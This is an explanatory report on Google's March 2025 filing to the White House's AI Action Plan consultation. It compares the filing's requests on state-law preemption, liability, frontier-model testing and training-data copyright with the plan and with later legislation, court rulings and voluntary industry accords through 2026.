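# Google's March 2025 submission to the US AI Action Plan

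## The White House request and Google's filing

On 13 March 2025 Google sent the White House twelve pages of advice on national policy for artificial intelligence (AI). It was responding to a request for information (RFI), a notice by which a US government body invites public comment before it writes a policy. In the filing, *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology...* (2025), Google asked for federal law that would override state laws on the most capable AI models, for access to public data for training, for lighter export controls and for more electricity for data centers. It also made many requests that drew less notice, from changes in patent procedure to standards for labeling synthetic media. The White House was gathering advice for its AI Action Plan, which it published on 23 July 2025.

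### The request for information

The process began on 23 January 2025, three days into Donald Trump's second term, when he signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025). Trump had already rescinded Joe Biden's main order on AI. The new order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in the field. It also gave his advisers for science, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security 180 days to write a plan, according to the text in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*.

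The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the request for information on 6 February and took comments until 15 March. The law firm Mintz (2025) called the request open-ended, though OSTP did name data centers, chips, open-source development and government procurement among its topics. OSTP also set a direction. It wanted priority actions that would secure American dominance and spare private companies "unnecessarily burdensome requirements", according to *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, the page where NITRD, the federal office for computing research, later posted the comments. Mintz reported a first count of 8,755 comments. The published collection, which excludes duplicates and irrelevant submissions, holds 10,068.

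### What Google sent

Google divided its filing into three parts. "Invest in AI" takes up about five of the twelve pages and covers energy, export controls, research funding and a "pro-innovation" federal framework. Google's requests on state law, training data, patents, skills and immigration fall under that framework. A shorter part on government adoption urges federal agencies to buy AI and cloud services faster, and from several vendors whose products work together. The last part, on promotion abroad, covers technical standards, security tests that other countries would accept, and diplomacy against foreign rules that hold back American products. It also covers issues that matter at least as much within the United States, such as who should be liable when someone misuses a model and how much a developer must disclose.

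The filing's tone is courteous, optimistic and close to the administration's own. Google concedes that bad actors can misuse AI, but complains that policymakers have for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and ignored how misguided regulation harms innovation and competitiveness. Google adds that this is beginning to change under Trump.

Google's filing mentions Artificial General Intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work, once, on page 10. It cites "progress toward" AGI as one reason for new federal efforts on leadership and national security, but doesn't define the term, give a date or describe what might follow. In the surrounding paragraphs, Google asks the Commerce Department to lead on voluntary evaluations of major AI risks. It also wants the government to be able to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose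 systems of their time, for dangers in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google's blog summary omits both AGI and the complaint about excessive attention to risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic also made submissions. Tech Brew (2025), a technology newsletter, counted the word "freedom" 22 times in OpenAI's 15 pages and found that China featured prominently in all three companies' filings. Google's filing fits that description least well. It mentions China twice, both times in a passage on patents, and otherwise refers more vaguely to a global competition.

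The main aims differed too. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, mainly wanted lighter regulation so that American companies could outcompete Chinese ones. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put security first, arguing for stricter export controls and for compulsory testing if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks. Microsoft wrote at length about trust, reasoning that people and organizations will not adopt a technology they do not trust, and asked the government to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) properly. Google favored voluntary evaluations and was impatient with regulation, which put it somewhere between OpenAI and Anthropic.

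### Who else answered

*The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), is the fullest early survey of the responses. The researchers read 45 responses closely and used a language model to sort all 10,068. They first compared OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The two models agreed about 99% of the time on the type of institution behind a comment and about 85% of the time on the comment's outlook, and the researchers chose Gemini because it was much cheaper. Gemini assigned each comment a primary and a secondary outlook from a list of six: accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI and national security hawk. It also flagged comments without meaningful policy content, such as a request to bring data centers to Utah, and the researchers discarded 485. Of the remaining 9,583, 16 came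 from Big Tech, 249 from smaller technology firms and venture capitalists, and 9,318 from civil society.

For the last figure, the researchers counted every private individual, trade association and large company outside technology as civil society, so JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo share a category with the Electronic Frontier Foundation. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, put the number of comments from organizations of all kinds at about 755. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) removed very short comments and form letters from 40 federal consultations on AI, and businesses were the largest group among the 2,664 comments left. The 16 companies appear vastly outnumbered only if a one-paragraph note counts as much as a twelve-page filing.

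Carvão and colleagues group Google with two of the six camps, depending on the issue. They place it with the responsible AI advocates because it supports model cards (short public documents that describe a model and its limits) and wants rules in proportion to the risk of each application. On preemption, where federal law overrides state law on the same subject, they place it with the accelerationists, alongside Meta and the venture firm True Ventures. They leave Google out of both camps in their closing list of typical members. This seems a fair reading of the filing, although Google conceded little by taking the "responsible" positions, since it describes model cards as already an industry norm.

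Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed each request in the filing and judged the whole to be mostly "Ordinary Decent Corporate Lobbying". He liked the proposals on energy and patent review and much of the material on government adoption, but thought other parts were self-serving. He had called OpenAI's submission toxic and Anthropic's relatively strong, and he was modestly disappointed by Google's. His main objection was that Google's proposed strategy ignored existential risk, the possibility that AI leads to human extinction or something comparably final. He also expects AI to transform human life even if all goes well, and he thought the strategy failed to account for that.

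The text supports him. Every grave danger Google names involves people misusing or attacking a model, and it does not mention that developers could lose control of a system. Google had a tactical reason for this silence, since Vice President JD Vance had publicly dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" a month earlier. Mowshowitz grants that every respondent had to weigh candor against the chance of being heard. But Anthropic was writing to the same readers and still asked for mandatory tests.

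Members of the public were harsher, mostly about copyright. Tran and colleagues reproduce two nearly identical comments, from an animation artist and a small business owner, that attack OpenAI and Google for their "recent demand to create special carve outs in copyright law".

### The Action Plan and how to grade it

*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) is a 28-page document signed by Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who held the three posts that Trump had made responsible for it. Its three pillars are accelerating innovation, building AI infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. Each pillar contains a list of recommended actions, usually with the agency that should take them. IAPP describes the plan as advisory and without force of law, and CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, notes that its proposals extend only to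 what federal agencies can do with their existing tools. On the day the plan was released, Trump also signed three executive orders that do bind agencies, covering data center permits, AI exports and "woke AI" in government.

Within days, Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan* reported that the administration appeared ready to give OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other major companies nearly everything they had asked for, except copyright exemptions for training. The rest of the article is about what the companies stood to lose, chiefly through uncertainty over which state laws would survive and through political tests for government contracts. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes praise from Amazon, but also from American Beverage, a trade group for soft-drink makers, so praise for the plan is poor evidence that a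 company got what it had requested.

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) offers better support. It used topic modeling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to compare the comments with the plan. It concluded that the plan mainly reflects private-sector concerns with security, policy and development, and gives less room to the worries of individuals. However, the plan can cover the same topic as a comment without taking the same position. Google and Anthropic both wrote about export controls, but Google wanted them eased and Anthropic wanted them tightened. No plan could give both companies nearly everything they wanted on that subject, so Engadget's claim needs checking against each company's requests.

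For Google, four grades serve that purpose. Each compares a request in the filing with the text of the Action Plan:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Matched | The White House recommended in substance what Google asked for |
| Partly matched | It recommended a portion of the request, or a weaker or different means to the same end |
| Unanswered | It made no recommendation on the point |
| Contradicted | It recommended something that runs against the request |

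The grades are based only on the text of the AI Action Plan published on 23 July 2025. A request that the plan matched may not have led to any action since, and Google may have obtained something the plan did not address through a court or Congress.

### Why a match does not prove influence

Even if the Action Plan matched Google's filing completely, that would not show that Google had influenced the White House. Trump signed his executive order seven weeks before Google filed, making AI dominance and opposition to burdensome rules official policy. Google's filing quotes the order and Vance's February speech at the Paris AI summit on its first page, and the Action Plan quotes the same speech on its own first page. Any similarity in language is therefore partly due to both documents borrowing from the administration.

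Other companies also made most of Google's larger requests. OpenAI, Meta and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted federal law to take precedence over state law, and Amazon and Anthropic pressed for more energy infrastructure. On the day the plan came out, Anthropic announced that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its response to OSTP. It cited easier federal procurement, computing resources for researchers, and support for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. Google had made similar requests on all three. CSET credited the 10,000 respondents in general. These accounts are compatible, and none of them shows how much any one company influenced the plan.

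Political scientists have worked on this problem for decades, mostly in connection with binding regulations. They call the worst case regulatory capture, in which regulated firms use their position to shape rules for their own benefit. Tran and colleagues draw on the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that a rule's agreement with one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. In the research they review, early studies found little sign that business comments had special influence, but later work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, with more data, found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. Agencies often cite a comment to reject it on the record. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding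 text.

Tran and colleagues found that, at equal length, comments from governments, universities, civil society and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Google's filing fits this pattern. Its footnotes cite one academic article, on patent quality, and three of Google's own web pages. The finding is evidence against the idea that companies capture regulators by flooding them with technical information, since business comments would then be expected to cite many sources. Companies could still capture regulators in other ways, since they also lobby, testify before Congress and speak through the press. Tran and colleagues could not test whether the comments influenced regulation, because many of the consultations have not yet produced any.

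Commenters' influence on the Action Plan is harder to trace than their influence on an ordinary rule. An agency that makes a regulation must consider the comments it receives, and its replies leave a record that a researcher like Love can count. OSTP was writing advice and had no such duty. Google's filing also ends with a standard declaration that lets the government reuse its contents "without attribution". The evidence of influence would be stronger if the plan contained a recognizable version of a Google proposal that few others had made and that the administration had not already announced.

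## State laws, liability and the testing of frontier models

Google's requests on regulation, spread across four of the filing's twelve pages, fit together as one plan. Congress would override state laws on frontier models. Existing regulators would handle uses of AI in their own fields, so a medical regulator would oversee medical AI. Liability would fall on whoever controls the step at which something goes wrong. Developers would publish model cards but keep their trade secrets. The Commerce Department would run voluntary tests of the most capable models for security risks, and other countries would accept the results.

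Under this design, a hospital or bank that uses AI could have binding obligations, while the company that built the model would have very few. Google accepts that frontier models deserve special attention from government, but it proposes only voluntary measures for them. Most of the objections question whether those measures are enough if state law no longer applies.

### One national rule or fifty

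Google argues that fragmented state rules would slow AI development and that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. The number of state laws preempted would depend on which of Google's two descriptions is used. The summary calls for preempting laws "on frontier AI development", while the body calls for preempting those "that affect frontier AI models", a much wider group. A law on how developers test their models fits both descriptions, but a law on hiring software fits only the second, and only because such software may run on a frontier model.

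Supporters of preemption usually start with the number of state AI bills. Fortune (2025) counted over 700 in March 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) reported 781 two weeks later. These counts cover AI bills of every kind, many of which will never pass, so they are a poor guide to how many conflicting rules a frontier developer faces.

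The situation of a company that must follow two states' laws at once is better evidence. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the California and Colorado rules on automated decisions in fields such as hiring, lending and housing, which take effect on 1 January 2027. California's rules apply only to systems that substantially replace human judgment, and they exempt businesses below certain revenue and data-use thresholds. Colorado's rules also cover systems that assist a decision, if their output materially influences the result, and they apply to organizations of any size. California requires a detailed notice before the decision and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out or appeal to a human. Colorado accepts a brief notice beforehand but requires a fuller explanation after an adverse decision. An employer that uses one screening tool in both states needs two legal analyses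 and two sets of notices.

That cost is real, but it comes from rules about uses of AI. The evidence that a patchwork of state laws is expensive is therefore strongest for laws that Google's narrower phrase would not cover.

The main objection to preemption is that states do nearly all the binding regulation of AI in the United States, so preempting them without a federal substitute would remove most of the existing rules. American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan* makes the related argument that states serve as laboratories of democracy, trying out rules on a small scale. Google asks for a "unified national framework" but describes few requirements it would impose on developers. OpenAI was more explicit about the bargain. According to Fortune, it wanted a narrow, voluntary federal scheme in which companies would let the government test their models in return for exemption from state regulation.

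The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* argues that Congress should legislate quickly, because a future administration could easily undo this one's executive actions, and that preemption has to be part of the discussion. This is a good argument for a statute, but it doesn't show how much the statute should require of developers.

### From the moratorium to the Action Plan

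In May 2025, two months after Google filed, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions for ten years, with exceptions such as laws that apply equally to other technologies. This moratorium was broader than the preemption Google had requested, because it covered far more than frontier models, and it created no national framework. In the Senate, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz revised it so that states would have had to comply to receive federal broadband money. Advocates for states' rights and for children's online safety argued that the moratorium would hurt consumers, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

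Three weeks later the White House published the Action Plan, which relied on two weaker tools rather than asking Congress to try again. First, the Office of Management and Budget would work with agencies that run AI-related discretionary programs so that they consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where state rules might make it less effective. Axios (2025) called the passage a nod to Cruz's failed attempt. Second, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would review whether state AI rules interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025) thought this could give the FCC a more prominent role and affect how far states can enforce their own AI laws. But the FCC's powers under the act concern communications networks, and most state AI laws have little to do with those.

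The White House also wrote that states should stay free to pass "prudent laws" that do not hold innovation back too much. The plan defined neither "prudent" nor "burdensome", so a state legislator could not tell from it which bills would cost the state money. The plan partly matched Google's request on preemption, as it also sought to reduce state rules but left every state law in force.

### Two state laws under three proposals

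Laws in Colorado and California show how differently these proposals would work. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 regulated uses of AI, requiring developers and deployers (organizations that use a system) to take reasonable care against discrimination by AI in important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, regulates the developers of frontier models. The largest must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents.

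| Proposal | Colorado's AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's request | Survives the narrower wording; at risk under the wider one | Preempted under either wording |
| Ten-year moratorium, House version | Unenforceable | Unenforceable |
| Action Plan | Stays in force; the state may lose some federal funding | Stays in force; the state may lose some federal funding |

SB 53 is the clearest target of Google's request, but its requirements are close to what Google says developers already do. Google published its own framework for severe risks in 2024 and describes model cards and technical reports as an industry norm. SB 53 also allows developers to redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. Google's stated objections to disclosure therefore have little force against this law, so its objection must be that a state is imposing it.

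Colorado's law is closer to the kind of regulation Google prefers because it addresses specific applications, but it added new duties across many sectors, whereas Google would build on existing rules. The administration nevertheless singled it out. Trump complained in his executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to produce false results.

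The Colorado act never took effect. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued over it in April 2026, and in May the state replaced it with a narrower law that drops the requirements for impact assessments and a risk management framework. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to wider worries about overregulation, and cites the administration's preemption efforts and Europe's delay of its own AI Act as signs of them. Federal pressure may thus have helped weaken a state law that no federal statute had overridden, although Colorado had its own reasons to revise an act that many businesses disliked.

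### Regulating uses

Google wants AI regulated by application because risk depends on context. An autocorrect feature, for example, needs different treatment from a tool in an emergency room. Google says existing regulators know their fields and government should intervene directly "only where demonstrably necessary". The company also prefers technical standards to definitions and thresholds written into law, since standards can keep pace with the technology.

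Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who reviewed the filing request by request, thinks regulation by use imposes separate rules and paperwork on the many ordinary applications that do most of the good. He thinks it does little about the gravest dangers, which come from what a highly capable model can do in general, whatever its seller intended it for. Hospital and banking regulators, for example, have no role if someone steals a model before its release or if the model causes harm inside the developer's own systems.

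Google's proposal would have the government test frontier models themselves for dangerous capabilities, but a developer could decline the test or release the model whatever the result. The dispute with Mowshowitz is about whether any binding duty should apply to a model before anyone has put it to a particular use. Google's division of labor is sensible for someone who expects harm to come mainly from careless deployment, but much less so for someone who expects the models themselves to become dangerous.

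The White House's Action Plan relied on existing regulators but did not adopt Google's principle that regulation as a whole should follow uses in proportion to their risk. It suggested that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, and it proposed trial schemes under agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration. This request was *partly matched*.

### Liability and disclosure

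Google argues that liability for each step in an AI system's lifecycle should fall on the actor with the most control over that step. A developer often cannot see how a deployer is using its model, while the deployer can monitor users and keep logs. In Google's view, the developer should supply documentation that lets the deployer comply with the law.

Google then goes further and writes that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", with no exception for misuse that the developer could foresee or easily prevent. Suppose a company releases a model without safeguards, knowing that it will readily help strangers break into computer networks. Under Google's first principle, the company should be responsible for leaving out the safeguards because it controlled them, but under the second it would not be. American product law is stricter, and manufacturers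 can be liable for failing to guard against misuse they should have foreseen.

Developers have a case for some protection from liability. A general-purpose model has millions of users, and a developer that had to pay for every crime committed with it might not release it. The problem is worst for open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer being able to monitor them. But a rule that protected developers who had taken reasonable precautions would address this concern and be much narrower than what Google requested.

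Under Colorado's new law, when an automated system contributes to unlawful discrimination, courts divide fault between developer and deployer according to their relative responsibility. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended and the system materially contributed to the violation. Holland & Knight (2026) adds that the law voids contract terms that shift the cost of a company's own discrimination to someone else, and that only the state attorney general can enforce the law. Google got something close to the liability rule it wanted from a state legislature, but only for discrimination.

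The Action Plan did not say how liability should be divided between developers, deployers and users. Its nearest passage concerns the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The White House wanted a review of investigations begun under Biden, to make sure they did not advance "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It also wanted the FTC to seek changes to past orders that had the same effect, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) called a marked departure from traditional practice. These steps could spare particular companies trouble with the FTC.

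The submission also left the question of disclosure unresolved. Google asked the government to encourage model cards and to oppose any mandate that would expose trade secrets, help competitors copy a product or show attackers how to get around a model's protections. The last concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of a safeguard can help someone defeat it. But a voluntary norm lets the developer decide when to follow it. Twelve days after filing, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. It called the release experimental and published a card about three weeks later.

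### Test once, run everywhere

Google's most distinctive proposal in this area is home-government testing, which it sums up as "test once, run everywhere". It would work in four steps:

1. A developer builds a model with capabilities that matter to national security, such as skill at cyberattacks or knowledge useful for biological weapons.
2. The developer works with its own government on a narrow set of rigorous tests for those dangers. For Google this would mean the Commerce Department, whose testing body is CAISI.
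3. Under reciprocity arrangements, other governments accept the home government's evaluation.
4. The developer can sell the model in those countries without further government evaluations there.

Some tests of frontier models need classified knowledge that few governments have, and repeating them in twenty countries would cost a lot and might reveal little. Google also fears that a foreign government could use pre-release testing as a disguised trade barrier.

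Other governments, however, would have to trust tests run by the United States, whose declared policy is to dominate the industry, on models made by its own leading companies. Google also leaves the standard unclear. A developer must be able to "demonstrate collaboration" with its government, which isn't the same as passing a test, and Google does not explain what should happen if a model does badly. Reciprocity also carries a risk for the United States, which would have to accept other governments' tests in return. Google limits this risk by referring to "aligned countries", which presumably excludes China.

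In a similar arrangement, the United States and the European Union rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. They began doing so only after each had assessed the other's inspectors, and both legally require factories to meet set standards. A voluntary American testing program for AI models would give a foreign regulator less to rely on.

The White House took up the domestic half of the idea, Google's request for a government testing capacity. It recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier systems for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", and that federal agencies recruit leading AI researchers to do such work. CAISI's predecessor had already signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The White House also wanted allies to buy American AI and copy American export controls, but it did not recommend that they accept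 American test results, which was the foreign half of the idea.

### The position in December 2026

The executive order of December 2025 went well beyond the Action Plan. Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they regulate interstate commerce. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband program. The FCC was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, which could directly affect SB 53. Trump also ordered a proposal for federal legislation to preempt state AI laws, but exempted laws on child safety, laws on states' own use of AI and most rules on data centers.

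An executive order cannot repeal a state law. GLACIS, a compliance company, noted in June 2026 that only Congress or a court could preempt state AI rules and that neither had done so. That month Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, wording very close to Google's narrower version. In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks and, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), undergo audits twice a year. Unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a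 safety group as saying that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would also override state AI laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Google had asked in 2025 for preemption alongside voluntary tests, but by late 2026 the main drafts in Congress paired preemption with binding duties. A developer might reasonably prefer SB 53 to some of these drafts.

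The administration kept to voluntary arrangements. An order of mid-2026 invited developers to give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks, with a 30-day window for review. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stressed that the order gave the government no power to approve or block a release. Google had proposed this kind of testing.

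On 29 September 2026 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term the administration uses for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Two weeks later the federal task force on AI told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

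In December the six companies agreed on dates. By the end of the month each is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent committee of its board hold a review by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

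Google has thus accepted outside auditors and board review. It offered neither in the filing, although it had asked the government to help build a private evaluation industry. None of the dated commitments concerns state law. 葉 (2026) reports in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* that Illinois has passed an AI safety law requiring annual independent audits. Preemption as broad as Google requested in 2025 could strike down such a requirement, leaving only the audits Google has accepted voluntarily.

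## Training data: copyright, privacy and patents

Google also asked the White House to protect developers' access to the text, images and other material used to train models. It said copyright, privacy and patent law can block this access. Copyright and privacy law clearly can, since a web page may contain both a copyrighted article and someone's personal details. Patents are an odd addition, because Google's patent request is about lawsuits over AI technology and has almost nothing to do with data.

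### Existing rules or a new exemption

Training a model involves copying works, often millions of them, and copying normally requires the owner's permission. The main exception in American law is fair use. A court weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the work's market. A "transformative" use, one that does something new with the work, does better on the first factor.

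Google says fair use and text-and-data-mining exceptions, which permit copying for computer analysis, let AI systems learn from public material "without significantly impacting rightsholders". It says they also spare developers unpredictable, imbalanced and lengthy negotiations with data holders. Google offers no evidence about rightsholders' losses, although courts must consider market harm when deciding whether a use is fair.

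In its filing, Google praises existing rules, drafts no statute and requests no new exemption. Some press reports described a bolder request. Engadget ran the headline *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption to train their AI*, and CJR's *The Battle over AI and Copyright Enters a New Phase* (2025) said both companies endorsed weaker copyright and the "codification" of a right to train. MLex's *Google seeks AI investment, adoption from US government* (2025) was closer to the filing with the phrase "continued fair use exceptions".

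Google is partly to blame for the confusion. The United States has no general statute on text and data mining, so the part of Google's phrase about such exceptions describes foreign law. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, explains in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (2025) that the United States and Israel rely on fair use, while Japan, Singapore and the European Union have written express exceptions. A month before the filing, Google (2025) showed that it knew the difference by praising Japan and Singapore to the British government for exceptions that cover commercial uses. Google never says that Congress should write a similar exception, though a reader could take the filing as a hint that it should.

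Google also had good reason to be content with fair use. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that fair use covered its scanning of millions of books for a searchable index, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled the same about its copying of Oracle's code for Android phones.

OpenAI (2025) was much more alarmed than Google, writing that if Chinese developers had unfettered access to data and American companies lacked fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". It complained that American statutes do not clearly protect training, and that Europe's exception lets rightsholders opt out. Google made no such argument about China, as Axios' *Alden newspapers slam OpenAI's, Google's AI proposals* (2025) pointed out, but many critics treated the two companies' positions as the same.

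### The case for licensing

More than 400 film and music figures, including Ben Stiller, Cate Blanchett and Paul McCartney, sent the White House an open letter opposing both proposals. According to TheWrap's *Ben Stiller, Aubrey Plaza Among More Than 400 Stars Who Urge Trump*, they said arts and entertainment support 2.3 million Americans and $229 billion in annual wages. They saw no reason to let rich companies "freely exploit" that work.

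Alden Global Capital, an investment firm that owns newspapers, ran an editorial in more than 60 dailies. The editorial, as quoted in MediaPost's *License to Steal*, accused OpenAI and Google of arguing that America could defeat the Chinese Communist Party only by letting them steal journalists' work. This is a hostile but recognizable version of OpenAI's position, but it misrepresents Google's. Alden was suing OpenAI and Microsoft at the time.

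The News/Media Alliance, which represents over 2,200 American publishers, argued in its own submission that publishers should not have to subsidize AI, just as cloud companies should not have to give away computing. It counted over 100 publicly reported licensing deals and named Google among the buyers. It wanted developers to disclose what they collect, so that publishers know when they have content to license. OpenAI also disliked opt-outs, but the Alliance opposed them for the opposite reason, that small publishers cannot monitor every web crawler and some crawlers ignore publishers' instructions.

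The publishers also told the White House that copyright law needed no revision and that the courts should settle the disputes. Google and its opponents therefore both defended current law but disagreed about what it allows.

Sag sided with the developers. He calculated that Meta's Llama 3 was trained on over 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), and that the *New York Times* would need about 158,500 years to print that many. He called licensing at that scale "a fantasy". He also warned that if American courts forbade unlicensed training, companies could train their models in Singapore or Japan and bring the models back to the US, since in his view a trained model is not itself a copy of the works.

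His arithmetic shows that no developer could build a frontier model from a few newspaper deals. It doesn't rule out collective licensing, in which one body grants rights on behalf of thousands of owners, as happens in music. Sag also sees a role for licenses to premium material behind paywalls. Support for his view went beyond industry. The Library Copyright Alliance's *LCA Comments on Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also urged courts to treat copying for AI as fair use.

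This dispute is partly circular. Lost licensing income can count as market harm under the fourth fair use factor, but owners lose that income only if developers needed a license. Each deal a developer signs makes it easier to argue that a licensing market exists, which strengthens the next plaintiff's case. Google's filing complains about slow negotiations but doesn't mention this legal effect of licensing deals.

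### The White House, the Copyright Office and the courts

The Action Plan has no recommendation on copyright, so this request went unanswered. But at the launch event on 23 July 2025, Trump said that AI developers could not be expected to pay for every article or book a model learns from. He called the idea "not doable" and remarked that China does not do it. OpenAI had made this argument, which Google had avoided.

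The Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, had already taken a more cautious position. In a draft report in May 2025, it said that fair use depends on facts such as where the training material came from and whether licenses were available, and that it was unlikely to cover copying from pirate sites to produce competing content. Trump then tried to dismiss Shira Perlmutter, the head of the office. She sued, and on 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court left in place an order that keeps her in office during the case, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* (2026).

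Courts have meanwhile reached different results on different facts:

| Case | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, trial court February 2025, appeal September 2026 | Not fair use | Ross used a legal publisher's summaries to build a competing research tool |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, June 2025 | Training was fair use; keeping a library of pirated books was not | The judge found training highly transformative and treated the piracy separately |
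| *Kadrey v. Meta*, June 2025 | Fair use | The authors produced too little evidence of market harm |

*Kadrey* was a limited win for developers. Judge Vince Chhabria thought that models could flood the market with competing works, a theory called market dilution, and that authors with better evidence would often succeed. Judge William Alsup rejected that kind of reasoning in *Bartz*. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and that a court approved the deal in July 2026. Mills calls the sum a benchmark for unlicensed training, but it settled claims over the pirated library, after Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful.

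*Ross* is the first of these disputes to produce an appeals ruling. Mills reads the Third Circuit's decision as holding that training is not fair use where a licensing market exists or is emerging. A rule that broad would endanger most commercial models. But Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, noted that the case differs from those against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI because Ross's tool was not generative, learned from summaries with little creativity, and competed directly with the summaries' publisher. The decision also binds only the federal courts in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware.

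The next big test is the group of suits against OpenAI in New York, whose plaintiffs include the *New York Times*. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement there supporting the developers. According to Sterne Kessler's *The DOJ Chimes In on Fair Use and AI* (2026), the department argued that courts should judge training separately from a model's outputs, because training teaches a model patterns in language and shows the public none of the original text. If an output copies a work, the department said, the owner can sue over that output. It also argued that general competition from AI counts as harm only if the outputs substitute for the particular work. The department called the Copyright Office's reasoning "threadbare" and took no position on training with pirated books.

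The department also argued that compulsory licensing would favor the largest developers because they can best afford to pay. This point is reasonable but awkward for Google, which could afford the licenses better than almost anyone.

In October the Copyright Alliance (2026), a group of rightsholders, answered that training serves no transformative purpose, that robust licensing markets already exist, and that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against fair use. It also argued that AI training differs from the book scanning in Google's 2015 court victory, which is binding precedent in New York's federal courts. In that case Google showed readers only snippets and pointed them to the books, whereas a chatbot can answer a question without sending anyone to the source. Williams (2026) reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that American courts had not settled the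 fair use question by 5 November.

The government's brief was more favorable to Google than the Action Plan had been, but it was closer to OpenAI's submission than to Google's. OpenAI, unlike Google, had asked the government to monitor litigation and weigh in when important principles were at risk, and had presented fair use as a matter of national security. The brief does not bind the judge. Sag had argued in 2025 that if the courts ruled against training, only Congress, not the executive, could reverse the result.

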